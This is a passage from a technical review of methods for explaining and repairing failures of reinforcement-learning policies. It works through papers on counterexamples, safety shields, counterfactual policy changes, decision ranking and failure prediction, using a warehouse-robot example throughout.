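In Debbi's example, the bound is 0.5 and the smallest counterexample has three traces with probabilities 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The first action gets the most blame, 0.60, which is the total probability of the three traces. The next action in the ranking gets 0.275. The first action ranks highest because all three traces start with it, but so does every other run from that state, safe or not.

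The robot's three-trace set gives an even less helpful ranking. Each state on the traces has responsibility 1, so only the masses matter:

| State and action | Calculation | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Start, set off | 0.04 + 0.019 | 0.059 |
| Aisle, any | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Junction, wait | 0.019 + 0.009 | 0.028 |

(The trace with two steps of waiting uses two different transitions at the junction, so its 0.009 counts twice.) The only action the engineer could usefully change comes last. The other two have no alternatives, but Debbi's definition of blame doesn't depend on whether an alternative exists.

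A larger set would correct part of this. If the set included all the robot's crashes, waiting would have more blame than the aisle, but setting off would still have a blame of 0.14 even though it isn't a choice.

Debbi tested the method on two network protocols. The counterexamples had between 8 and 324 traces, and the ranking took at most eight seconds. For the Ethernet-type protocol, Debbi reports that changing the highest-ranked commands brought the probability below the threshold. But the property in that test set an upper limit on the probability that both stations deliver their data successfully. Almost anything that disrupts the protocol would lower that probability, so this result is weak evidence that the ranking finds faults.

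### The risk of a single action

If the model includes the actions that the policy didn't take, a program can calculate how dangerous each of them is. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain shields, which are programs that block actions whose risk is too high. The paper defines the risk of a state as the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of an action is the probability of failure if the agent takes it once and then always acts as safely as possible, which equals the average risk of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.

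An action is safe if its risk is at most a threshold ε. States that have not yet failed fall into three classes. In a safe state every action is safe, in a critical state only some are, and in a dangerous state none is. An unsafe action in a critical state is a good candidate for a driver, because the agent has a safer action available. In a dangerous state, the cause may be an earlier choice or the environment.

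For the robot, crossing has a risk of 0.01. Waiting once and then crossing has a risk of

0.02 + 0.90 · 0.01 = 0.029.

In the aisle, the risk is 0.08 whatever the robot does. If the engineer sets ε to 0.05, the bound in the robot's requirement, the aisle counts as dangerous and the junction counts as safe. The shield then never blocks waiting, because waiting one more step always has a risk of only 0.029. The robot keeps waiting, and its failure probability stays at 0.14.

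The definition assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action in question, but the robot doesn't, so the extra risks of its many steps add up. Each step of waiting adds 0.029 − 0.01 = 0.019 to the probability of failure compared with crossing, and the robot waits an average of five steps per run. Multiplying the two gives 0.095, exactly the difference between its failure probability of 0.14 and the 0.045 it could have had.

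A policy's failure probability always exceeds the lowest possible one by a sum over all its choices, provided that runs end after finitely many steps on average. Each choice contributes the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable failure probability, multiplied by the average number of times the policy makes it per run. Unlike the logarithms, this sum identifies what drives failure, because it attributes the whole excess to the waiting and none to the aisle, where no action is better than another.

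With a threshold of 0.02, the junction becomes critical and the shield blocks waiting. To explain why, Rieder and colleagues build a counterexample set for the blocked action. They fix a policy that takes this action in the current state and the safest action everywhere else, then run Han and colleagues' search on the policy's Markov chain, with the shield's threshold as the bound. For waiting, the set has two traces. The robot either crashes while it waits (probability 0.02) or survives the wait, then crosses and crashes (probability 0.009).

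Such a set is better evidence about a choice than an ordinary counterexample set, because none of its probability mass comes from later bad choices. The threshold still matters, because such a set also exists for every action in the aisle, where the engineer can do nothing about the risk. She needs the classification into critical and dangerous states to tell which case she is looking at.

One test of this method used Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery tiles and holes on which each move has a 5% chance of going in another direction. At one position, the shield blocked a move to the north, and the traces in its explanation had a total probability mass of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. The method also summarises the classes of states and actions in small decision trees. In the largest of four motorway tasks, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, while the tree that classifies states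 had 57 nodes and the trees that explain actions had 45 on average.

Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in their trees and leave a user study to future work. The trees explain the shield, not the learned policy. An engineer can see which actions would be risky in each state, but she would have to find out separately how often the policy reaches those states and takes those actions. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus on frequently visited states next.

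### The smallest change that would meet the bound

Another way to find the behaviours that drive failure is to search for a better policy that differs as little as possible from the learned one. Kobialka and colleagues (2025), cited in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025), do this for Markov decision processes. They compute minimal changes to a strategy that make it reach desirable states with high probability, and they call the result a counterfactual strategy.

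What counts as the smallest change depends on how one measures it. If the engineer counts the states in which the action changes, the answer for the robot is one state, where it should cross instead of wait. If she allows sampled actions and measures the change in their probabilities, the robot needs to cross with probability q at each step, where q is as small as possible. The failure probability is then

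0.04 + 0.5 · (0.02 − 0.01q) / (0.10 + 0.90q),

and it drops to 0.05 at q = 9/14, or about 0.64. This policy only just complies, so a small error in the model would put it back over the limit. Crossing every time is a larger change by this measure, but it is safer and easier to explain.

Sometimes no change to the policy can satisfy the requirement. If the bound were 0.03, the aisle alone would push the probability of failure above it. Gigante and colleagues, working in a setting without probabilities, look for the smallest change to the planning problem rather than to the plan. In one example, a driver has to deliver goods but starts at a coffee shop and can't reach the truck at the depot. Moving the driver to the depot makes the problem solvable. For the robot, the equivalent change would be a better sensor.

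### When two choices are needed together

Testing one change at a time can go wrong if choices interact. Suppose a different robot carries goods over a ramp. It first chooses a high or a low stack, then drives fast or slowly. The learned policy stacks high and drives fast, and the robot tips over with probability 0.10. Here are two ways in which the ramp might work:

| Stack | Speed | Tips over if both are needed | Tips over if either is enough |
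|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High | Slow | 0 | 0.10 |
| Low | Fast | 0 | 0.10 |
| Low | Slow | 0 | 0 |

If a failure requires both choices, a lower stack would reduce the failure probability by 0.10, and so would driving slowly. These effects add up to 0.20, twice the total failure probability, because either change alone would prevent every failure. Both effects are correct, but an engineer can't add them or treat them as shares of the failure probability.

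If either choice is enough to tip the robot over, changing only one of them has no effect on the probability of failure. An engineer who tested them one by one would conclude that neither choice matters, although changing both would prevent every failure. Baier and colleagues describe the same weakness in a verification method that changes the model in one state at a time and so misses deeper dependencies. A refinement based on Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causes allows other changes before testing a choice. By that test, each of the two choices is a cause, with a responsibility of 1/2.

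An engineer who wants shares that add up to the total can use the Shapley value, which game theorists developed for dividing a joint gain among players. The engineer makes the changes one after another in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If both choices are needed, the first change contributes the full 0.10, and if either is enough, the second does. Each choice is changed first in half the orders and second in the other half, so its share is 0.05 in both cases.

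The shares now have the right sum, but they are the same in both cases, even though the engineer needs one repair in the first and two in the second. She can plan repairs better from the full table of combinations. That table is small for two choices, but it has more than a million rows for 20 choices with two options each. She can't distinguish the cases by the failure trace either, because "stacked high, drove fast, tipped over" has probability 0.10 in both.

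### Would this particular run have failed anyway?

All the comparisons so far are between policies, averaged over many runs. After an accident, people often ask about a single run. For example, if a robot waited at a junction and crashed, they may ask whether it would still have crashed if it had crossed instead of waiting.

We can't tell from the transition table whether this robot, which crashed while waiting, would also have crashed if it had crossed. The table lists how often each action leads to a crash, but not how often the same circumstances would cause a crash under both actions. Crossing leads to a crash half as often as waiting (0.01 against 0.02), so if every forklift that hits a crossing robot would also have hit a waiting one, half of the robots that crashed while waiting would have crashed while crossing too. If no circumstances would cause both crashes, all of them would have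 survived by crossing. Both possibilities are consistent with the table, so the probability that this robot would have crashed anyway is between 0 and 0.5.

One can remove the ambiguity by assuming a causal model, such as the popular Gumbel-max model, which specifies how hidden circumstances determine the outcome of every action. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities that hold for all causal models that fit the decision process. In a small example with three states, an action has two possible outcomes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Given an observed transition from another state, the Gumbel-max model gives counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Without further assumptions, each counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

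Such wide bounds are of little use over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability means the outcome would have been different only if the other action makes some alternative relatively more likely. Monotonicity means an observed outcome can't become less likely in the counterfactual case, and an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely. In their example, the bounds then shrink to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. For the robot, the assumptions only raise the lower bound from 0 to 0.01.

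An engineer can identify a behaviour that drives the probability of failure without a causal model. At the junction, a robot that crosses at once crashes with probability 0.01 and one that keeps waiting crashes with probability 0.20, whichever causal model is correct. She needs a causal model only to work out which of the recorded crashes a different choice would have prevented.

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) treats a related question for games, namely whether a player who lost a given play would have won by avoiding certain states while otherwise playing as similarly as possible. Answering it requires fixing the opponent's strategy, which the paper describes as a major restriction. In the robot's case, chance takes the opponent's place, and nobody knows what random outcomes would have followed if the robot had acted differently.

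A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also allows for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Its method takes one recorded run with a poor outcome and looks for the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen level. The changes must achieve this for all transition probabilities within the confidence intervals and all causal models that satisfy the paper's assumptions. For the robot's aisle crash, no number of action changes would help.

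The tests used runs of deliberately poor policies and models learned from 100,000 recorded runs. The number of changes was close to the number found with the exact model. With the Gumbel-max model it was often too small, so an engineer would have concluded that fewer actions were at fault than was safe to assume. On Frozen Lake, the average worst-case reward was −4.8 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model and 34.6 for the robust policies.

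The number of actions at fault also depends on which outcome the engineer compares the run with. In one recorded run, an agent on a grid walked into a fire. Changing only its second action, so that it turned back towards the start, would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would never have reached its goal. With two changes, including one to the step that led into the fire, it would have reached the goal in more than 60% of cases.

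## Experiments on whether explanations find the behaviour responsible

If a behaviour drives the probability of failure, replacing it should make the policy fail less often. The engineer can check this by arithmetic for the warehouse robot, where crossing at once lowers the failure probability from 0.14 to 0.045. For a trained network, she has to make the change and then run or verify the policy again. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation this way, including rankings of a policy's decisions and lists of obstacles in a car's way.

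### Replacing decisions at random

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, borrowed a method from software testing called fault localisation. It looks for a bug by running a program on many tests and scoring each line of code. A line scores high if failing tests execute it often and passing tests seldom do. Pouget and colleagues scored the states of an agent's environment instead:

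1. When the agent enters a state for the first time in a run, the program decides at random whether to keep the policy's action there or replace it with a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. The decision holds for the rest of the run.
2. At the end, the run passes or fails a test, such as earning more than a certain reward.
3. For each state, the program counts the passing and failing runs in which it kept the policy's action, and those in which it replaced the action.
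4. A formula turns these four counts into a score, which determines the state's rank.

Suppose an engineer applies this to the warehouse robot, with crossing as the default at the junction and a replacement in half of all cases. In 2,000 runs, she can expect these counts:

| Place | Crashes, action kept | Safe runs, action kept | Crashes, action replaced | Safe runs, action replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
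| Junction | 100 | 400 | 5 | 495 | 0.68 |
| Aisle | 40 | 460 | 40 | 460 | 0.50 |

The score here is Tarantula, one of the four formulas in the paper. It takes the fraction of crashes in which the program kept the policy's action and divides it by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction of safe runs. A score of 0.5 means that keeping the action makes no difference. (Pouget and colleagues wanted the decisions that earn the policy its reward, so for their purpose passing and failing runs have to change places, although the paper prints the formula in the form used for bugs.)

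In a warehouse where crossing was as dangerous as waiting, the junction would also score 0.50. The policy's own runs aren't enough to tell the two warehouses apart, but the random replacements provide the missing runs.

They also help with choices that interact. For example, the robot on the ramp can tip over if it either stacks high or drives fast. If it does both, changing only one choice has no effect. But if the program replaces each choice half the time, the robot tips over with probability 0.10 when the stack is high and 0.05 when it is low, because with a low stack it sometimes also drives slowly. The score would therefore detect the effect of both choices.

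To test their rankings, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's actions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. They then measured how many states they had to restore to recover 90% of the original reward. Their environments were CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid (finding the gap in a wall) and 23 Atari video games. The table shows some of the results, with a random ranking for comparison:

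| Environment | States restored, fault localisation | States restored, random | Steps decided by the policy, fault localisation | Steps decided by the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

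In CartPole and Pong, the ranking clearly found decisions that matter. The evidence from the other games is weaker than the share of restored states suggests. Fault localisation recovered 90% of the reward in 17 of the 23 Atari games, but in 13 of these the policy still decided at least 84% of the steps. In Phoenix, the policy decided more steps under fault localisation than under the random ranking. The figures also use the best of four formulas at each point, which gives fault localisation an advantage over a single random ranking.

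### Why frequent states can look important

Pouget and colleagues also ranked states by how often the agent visited them. Measured by the share of states restored, this ranking recovered the reward well, as expected, because restoring the most visited states means using the original policy as often as possible. Measured by the share of steps, it did much worse than fault localisation.

Selecting failure traces by their probability can mislead, because it also favours states the agent visits often. In CartPole, the pole is upright most of the time, but the policy's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling.

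The experiment is only an analogy, because Pouget and colleagues counted visits in all runs and measured reward instead of failure. The robot's repeated waiting shows that frequency can matter. But a ranking by visits reflects only how often the policy makes a choice, not how much harm the choice does.

In a later paper, *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) ranked clusters of states, on the theory that a single decision seldom matters much. In the game Bowling, ranking by visits did about as well as the best cluster ranking, even when measured by steps, and it reached 95% of the original reward sooner. In Krull, one of the cluster rankings beat all the others. Levin and Chockler suspect that Krull has states that the agent doesn't visit especially often and that have little effect individually but matter a great deal together. They recommend trying several rankings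 on each policy.

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaced the fault-localisation score with a direct estimate of each decision's effect. This effect is the expected reward with the policy's action minus the expected reward with a random action at the same step. On 20 grids with pools of lava, the new ranking did about as well as fault localisation. One would expect similar results, because fault localisation also replaces actions at random and so already roughly estimates the same effect.

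A decision can be important without being a mistake. Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad CartPole policy, ranking states by their importance to the good one. In the top 10% of states, the two policies chose the same action 80% of the time, and most of their differences were in lower-ranked states. An engineer who inspected only the bad policy's most important decisions would therefore mostly see correct ones. To find the causes of its failures, she needs to know where a different action would do better, and what she finds depends on the default action she uses for comparison. If the default is no better than the policy's own action, she will miss a mistake that a third action would have avoided.

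### Training an agent on critical subsystems

In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri used critical subsystems, the small parts of a model that violate the bound by themselves, to retrain agents that were still learning. While an agent explores, a statistical test monitors how often it reaches an unsafe state. If the rate is probably above the bound, exploration stops and a program takes over:

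1. It fits a small Markov decision process to all the recorded runs, merging similar states.
2. It computes several different subsystems that violate the bound, giving preference to actions that the agent currently rates highly.
3. It simulates runs inside each subsystem by replaying recorded transitions, and penalises the agent when a run reaches an unsafe state.

The agent then returns to exploring. The baselines were Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning used in the two continuous environments.

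| Environment | Safe runs, standard training | Safe runs, with subsystems | Rise in safe runs | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 29.9% | 57.2% | 91% | 39% |
| Frozen Lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 31% | 16% |
| Continuous grid | 54.8% | 68.7% | 25% | 31% |
| Mars rover | 68.1% | 77.5% | 14% | 29% |

The paper's abstract reports that safety violations fell by 40.3% on average. In the paper's table, however, 40.3% is the average relative rise in the share of safe runs, and violations fell by about 29% on average. More than half of the 40.3% comes from the first grid. The figures describe exploration during training, so they don't show how safe the finished policies were. The safer rover's average reward was also lower, at 0.86 instead of 0.95.

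Even with the smaller figure, training on the subsystems helped, but it is less clear that this was because they identified the faulty behaviour. The standard agents had no offline training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subsystems' content from the benefit of extra practice on failures. A better control would be an agent that replayed the same number of randomly chosen failing runs with the same penalties. If that agent became just as safe, finding a minimal subsystem would have been unnecessary.

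In the two environments with finitely many states, Ji and Filieri also tested a method that changes the reward during exploration to discourage unsafe behaviour. It produced 38.7% and 40.1% safe runs, fewer than training on subsystems, so discouragement alone doesn't account for the whole gain. On Frozen Lake, they also varied the penalty and the number of simulated runs per subsystem. The share of safe runs stayed between 40.4% and 45.8% for 20, 50 or 100 simulated runs, so practice beyond 20 runs made little difference. The agents practised on subsystems in every case, so this test doesn't show whether other failures would have worked as well.

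The simulation's design also makes the result weak evidence for an explanation. Each subsystem contains only one action per state, and every simulated run is supposed to end in an unsafe state. The penalty therefore lowers the value of every action leading to that state, including sensible ones. For the warehouse robot, it would lower the value of both setting off and waiting. During later exploration, the agent learns that setting off is harmless if it then crosses, and the value of setting off recovers. Training can therefore succeed even if the subsystem doesn't separate good choices from bad ones, because the agent does this itself by trying the alternatives.

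### Replacing the last action before a violation

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, changed individual actions and computed the effect exactly. Their agent was a room-cleaning robot that had to avoid collisions and save energy. Its neural policy had four hidden layers of 512 neurons each. They built the policy's Markov chain, computed the failure probability with Storm, and listed every state in which the policy's action could lead directly to a violation. For each state, they asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo what had gone wrong and which action would have been better. Then they put the suggested actions into the policy and recomputed the failure probability with Storm.

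The language model received a description of the environment, either in English or as code for the model checker PRISM. Gross and Spieker's baseline used no language model and took the policy's second choice in each listed state.

| Failure | Original policy | Advice from English description | Advice from PRISM code | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
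| Charges wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Switches rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idles wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

For the last three failures, the second choice worked as well as the best advice. Finding the right states was enough, and the language model added an explanation but no extra safety. For running out of energy, taking the second choice made the robot less safe, while the language model's advice reduced the failure probability by about a third. So changing the action in the same states can make the policy better or worse, depending on the replacement. The result also depended on the wording of the prompt, and the probability fell to 0.265 with an environment description written specifically for the energy problem.

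The explanations were less reliable than the repairs. Gross and Spieker reviewed the first 44 explanations for running out of energy and accepted about three quarters, counting an explanation as correct only if both the reasoning and the proposed action made sense. They acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. A policy can therefore become much safer even when about a quarter of the explanations used to change it are wrong. A sensible explanation may also recommend an action that hardly changes the total probability of a violation. The second run of the model checker helps identify unhelpful advice, and an engineer would discard the advice that raised the probability of idling wrongly from 0.023 to 0.050.

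The method repairs only the last action before a violation. A robot with an almost empty battery may have no good action left by then, and the choice that mattered may have come many steps earlier. Gross and Spieker don't report the lowest failure probability that any policy could reach, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 0.406 probability of failure is avoidable. Storm could calculate that minimum and the safest action in every state from the full decision process. A language model is then useful mainly for explaining the repair to a person, or for suggesting one when the decision process is too large to solve.

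### Which obstacles caused this crash

Some experiments change the environment and keep the policy fixed. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car whose neural controller steers it along a track with obstacles. For each of 32 runs that ended in a crash, they looked for a sufficient explanation, meaning a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when all the others are removed.

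A crash counts as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. Without this condition, a program could wrongly rule out an obstacle as a cause because the car still crashed somewhere else after the obstacle was removed. The explanation may contain only obstacles that the car's sensor detected before the crash.

The tracks had 6 to 15 obstacles, but the median explanation contained only two or three. Finding an explanation by trying every subset took a median of 64 simulations with 6 obstacles and 1,152 with 15. A faster method first removes random sets of obstacles to estimate which ones matter most. On the hardest tracks, it found equally small explanations in a median of 399 simulations, including 200 for the estimate. On the easiest tracks, the estimate used more simulations than it saved.

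An engineer who knows which obstacles are enough to cause a crash may still not know how to prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, give an example with six obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash. Yaacov and colleagues call this pair a necessary explanation, meaning a minimal set of obstacles whose removal changes the outcome.

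The experiments used two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 kinds of track and 100 crashes for each. The task was to prevent a crash by moving obstacles as little as possible, within 400 simulations. The explanation-based method used a third of the simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in them. It could not move the obstacle that the car had hit, because that would have been too easy. The experiments compared this method with random changes and with DeCaF, which learns from simulated successes and failures what a safe scene looks like.

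In LiteRacer, both the necessary explanations and the random changes prevented the crash every time. Preventing one particular crash is evidently easy there, so success alone is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The size of the change is more informative. On average, the necessary explanations led to smaller changes than random search in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and than DeCaF in 74. In MetaDrive, where preventing a crash was harder, the necessary explanations also had the highest success rate.

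This is good interventional evidence about obstacles, but an engineer can't remove them from a real road, and the explanation doesn't identify the steering decision she should change. The definition also requires only that this particular crash disappears, so the car may hit something else instead.

Both papers also assume that the environment is the only source of variation, so a given scene always produces the same run. Each explanation covers a single failure, whereas a probabilistic requirement concerns how often failures happen. To relate the explanations to that requirement, an engineer would have to sample crashes in proportion to their probability, explain each one, and count how often the same cause appears. She would then still have to change the policy and measure the failure probability again.

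### Predicting a failure and preventing it

A signal that predicts failure is useful for stopping a robot in time, even if it is unrelated to the cause. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for such signals inside OpenVLA, a neural network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They recorded 500 runs on ten household tasks, about half of them successful. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, translated OpenVLA's internal activity into 2,048 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. A simple statistical model then used these features to predict whether the run would fail.

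Rogers and colleagues wanted to predict failure while the robot could still succeed. They therefore restored saved moments of the simulation, let the policy continue several times from each, and estimated when its chance of recovery fell to 10% or less and stayed there. Before this point, the model gave a failing run a higher risk than a successful one in 71% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cautious threshold, the alarm caught 88% of the failures in time but went off in 64% of the successful runs. With a strict threshold, it caught 33% of the failures and went off in 14% of the successful runs.

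Some individual features were closely linked to failure. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. In these runs, the arm was almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move. The feature may reflect a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because a robot that is stuck is already failing. It may also partly reflect which task the robot was doing, since the policy succeeded in only 12% of runs on one task with moka pots but 80% on a task with a book. However, the 29 failures came from four tasks, so the task is less likely to be the whole explanation.

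Rogers and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe what happens when a feature becomes active, and tested whether the descriptions matched new video clips. The descriptions scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for shuffled descriptions, where 0.5 is chance. This test only shows whether a description fits the feature, and a description can fit perfectly even if the feature has no effect on the outcome.

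Predicting a crash can reveal little about its cause, as the warehouse example shows. A detector that uses only whether the robot has entered the junction or the aisle would rank a crashing run above a safe one in about 62% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The figure is exactly the same in the warehouse where crossing is as dangerous as waiting and no change at the junction would help. Testing whether feature 480 contributes to failure would require suppressing it and seeing whether the arm succeeds more often. Rogers and colleagues don't report such a test, though they cite other experiments in which changing internal features altered what a robot did. They describe their own findings as candidates for causal explanations.

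An intervention can work without showing where the mistake was. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, studied language models that had failed at problems in mathematics, science and programming. They tried five remedies:

- sampling a new answer
- making the choice of words more random at one point in the answer
- mixing the model's word probabilities with those of an earlier version of the model at a point chosen by a detector
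- doing the same at a random point
- doing the same throughout the answer.

The choice among these remedies was based on three numbers computed from the word probabilities in the failed answers: how widely the model had departed from its earlier version, how concentrated the departures were, and how much room there was for a different word at the worst point. Grouping the problems by such numbers and using the remedy that scored best in each group rescued 891 problems, compared with 860 for sampling new answers and 879 for mixing at a random point.

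Mixing at the point the detector chose worked about as well as mixing at a random point, so a successful rescue doesn't show that the reasoning had gone wrong where the mixing happened. The three numbers were useful for describing groups of failures, but they predicted the best remedy for an individual problem no better than a simple baseline did.

According to the paper's subtitle, failed traces show what is fixable "But Not by Reading Them". Islah and colleagues choose the remedy using word probabilities instead of the text. The probabilities include information about words the model could have chosen but didn't, which a reader of the text can't see. Failure traces from a Markov chain similarly leave out the transitions that could have occurred but didn't.

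### What people do with an explanation

An explanation may identify the right behaviour without helping the engineer who reads it. Pouget and colleagues say that any strong claim about whether their rankings make policies easier to interpret would require a user study, which they didn't conduct. Levin and Chockler say much the same about their clusters.

Pouget and colleagues point instead to research on programmers. A 2011 study found that programmers typically don't work through ranked lists of suspicious code in order, which raises doubts about how useful the lists are. A larger 2016 study found that professionals did substantially better with fault-localisation tools, even mediocre ones. The later result is encouraging, but a programmer can often see what is wrong with a suspicious line of code, whereas an engineer looking at a suspicious state of a neural policy sees only the state and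 the chosen action.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) aims to give explanations that readers can act on. It takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a similar sequence that would have avoided it. The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best sequences found so far. It favours sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, and do so as late as possible, because people find such explanations easier to use. If a car crashes, for example, "slow down a little just before the junction" is better advice than "never enter this street".

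A sequence must also pass two tests involving chance. It has to prevent the failure when the simulator repeats the same random events, such as the movements of the other cars, and it should prevent it with high probability when those events are different. The first test covers only this run, so an engineer who wants to change the policy needs the second. The program returns several different sequences so that a user can choose, for example, one that changes lanes over one that slows down.

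Gajcin and Dusparic mention that earlier user studies of counterfactual explanations in tasks without a sequence of decisions had mixed results, and that such explanations may give people false confidence. In their own user study, which uses a highway driving task, they compare ACTER's sequences with explanations that don't tell people what to do differently, and examine how well people can diagnose and correct a failure.

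The same design would work for counterexample sets. An experimenter could show some engineers the robot's three-trace counterexample and others its two trace groups with their masses, then ask each engineer for one repair. A model checker would score each repair by the failure probability that remains, so nobody would have to judge the engineers' reasoning.
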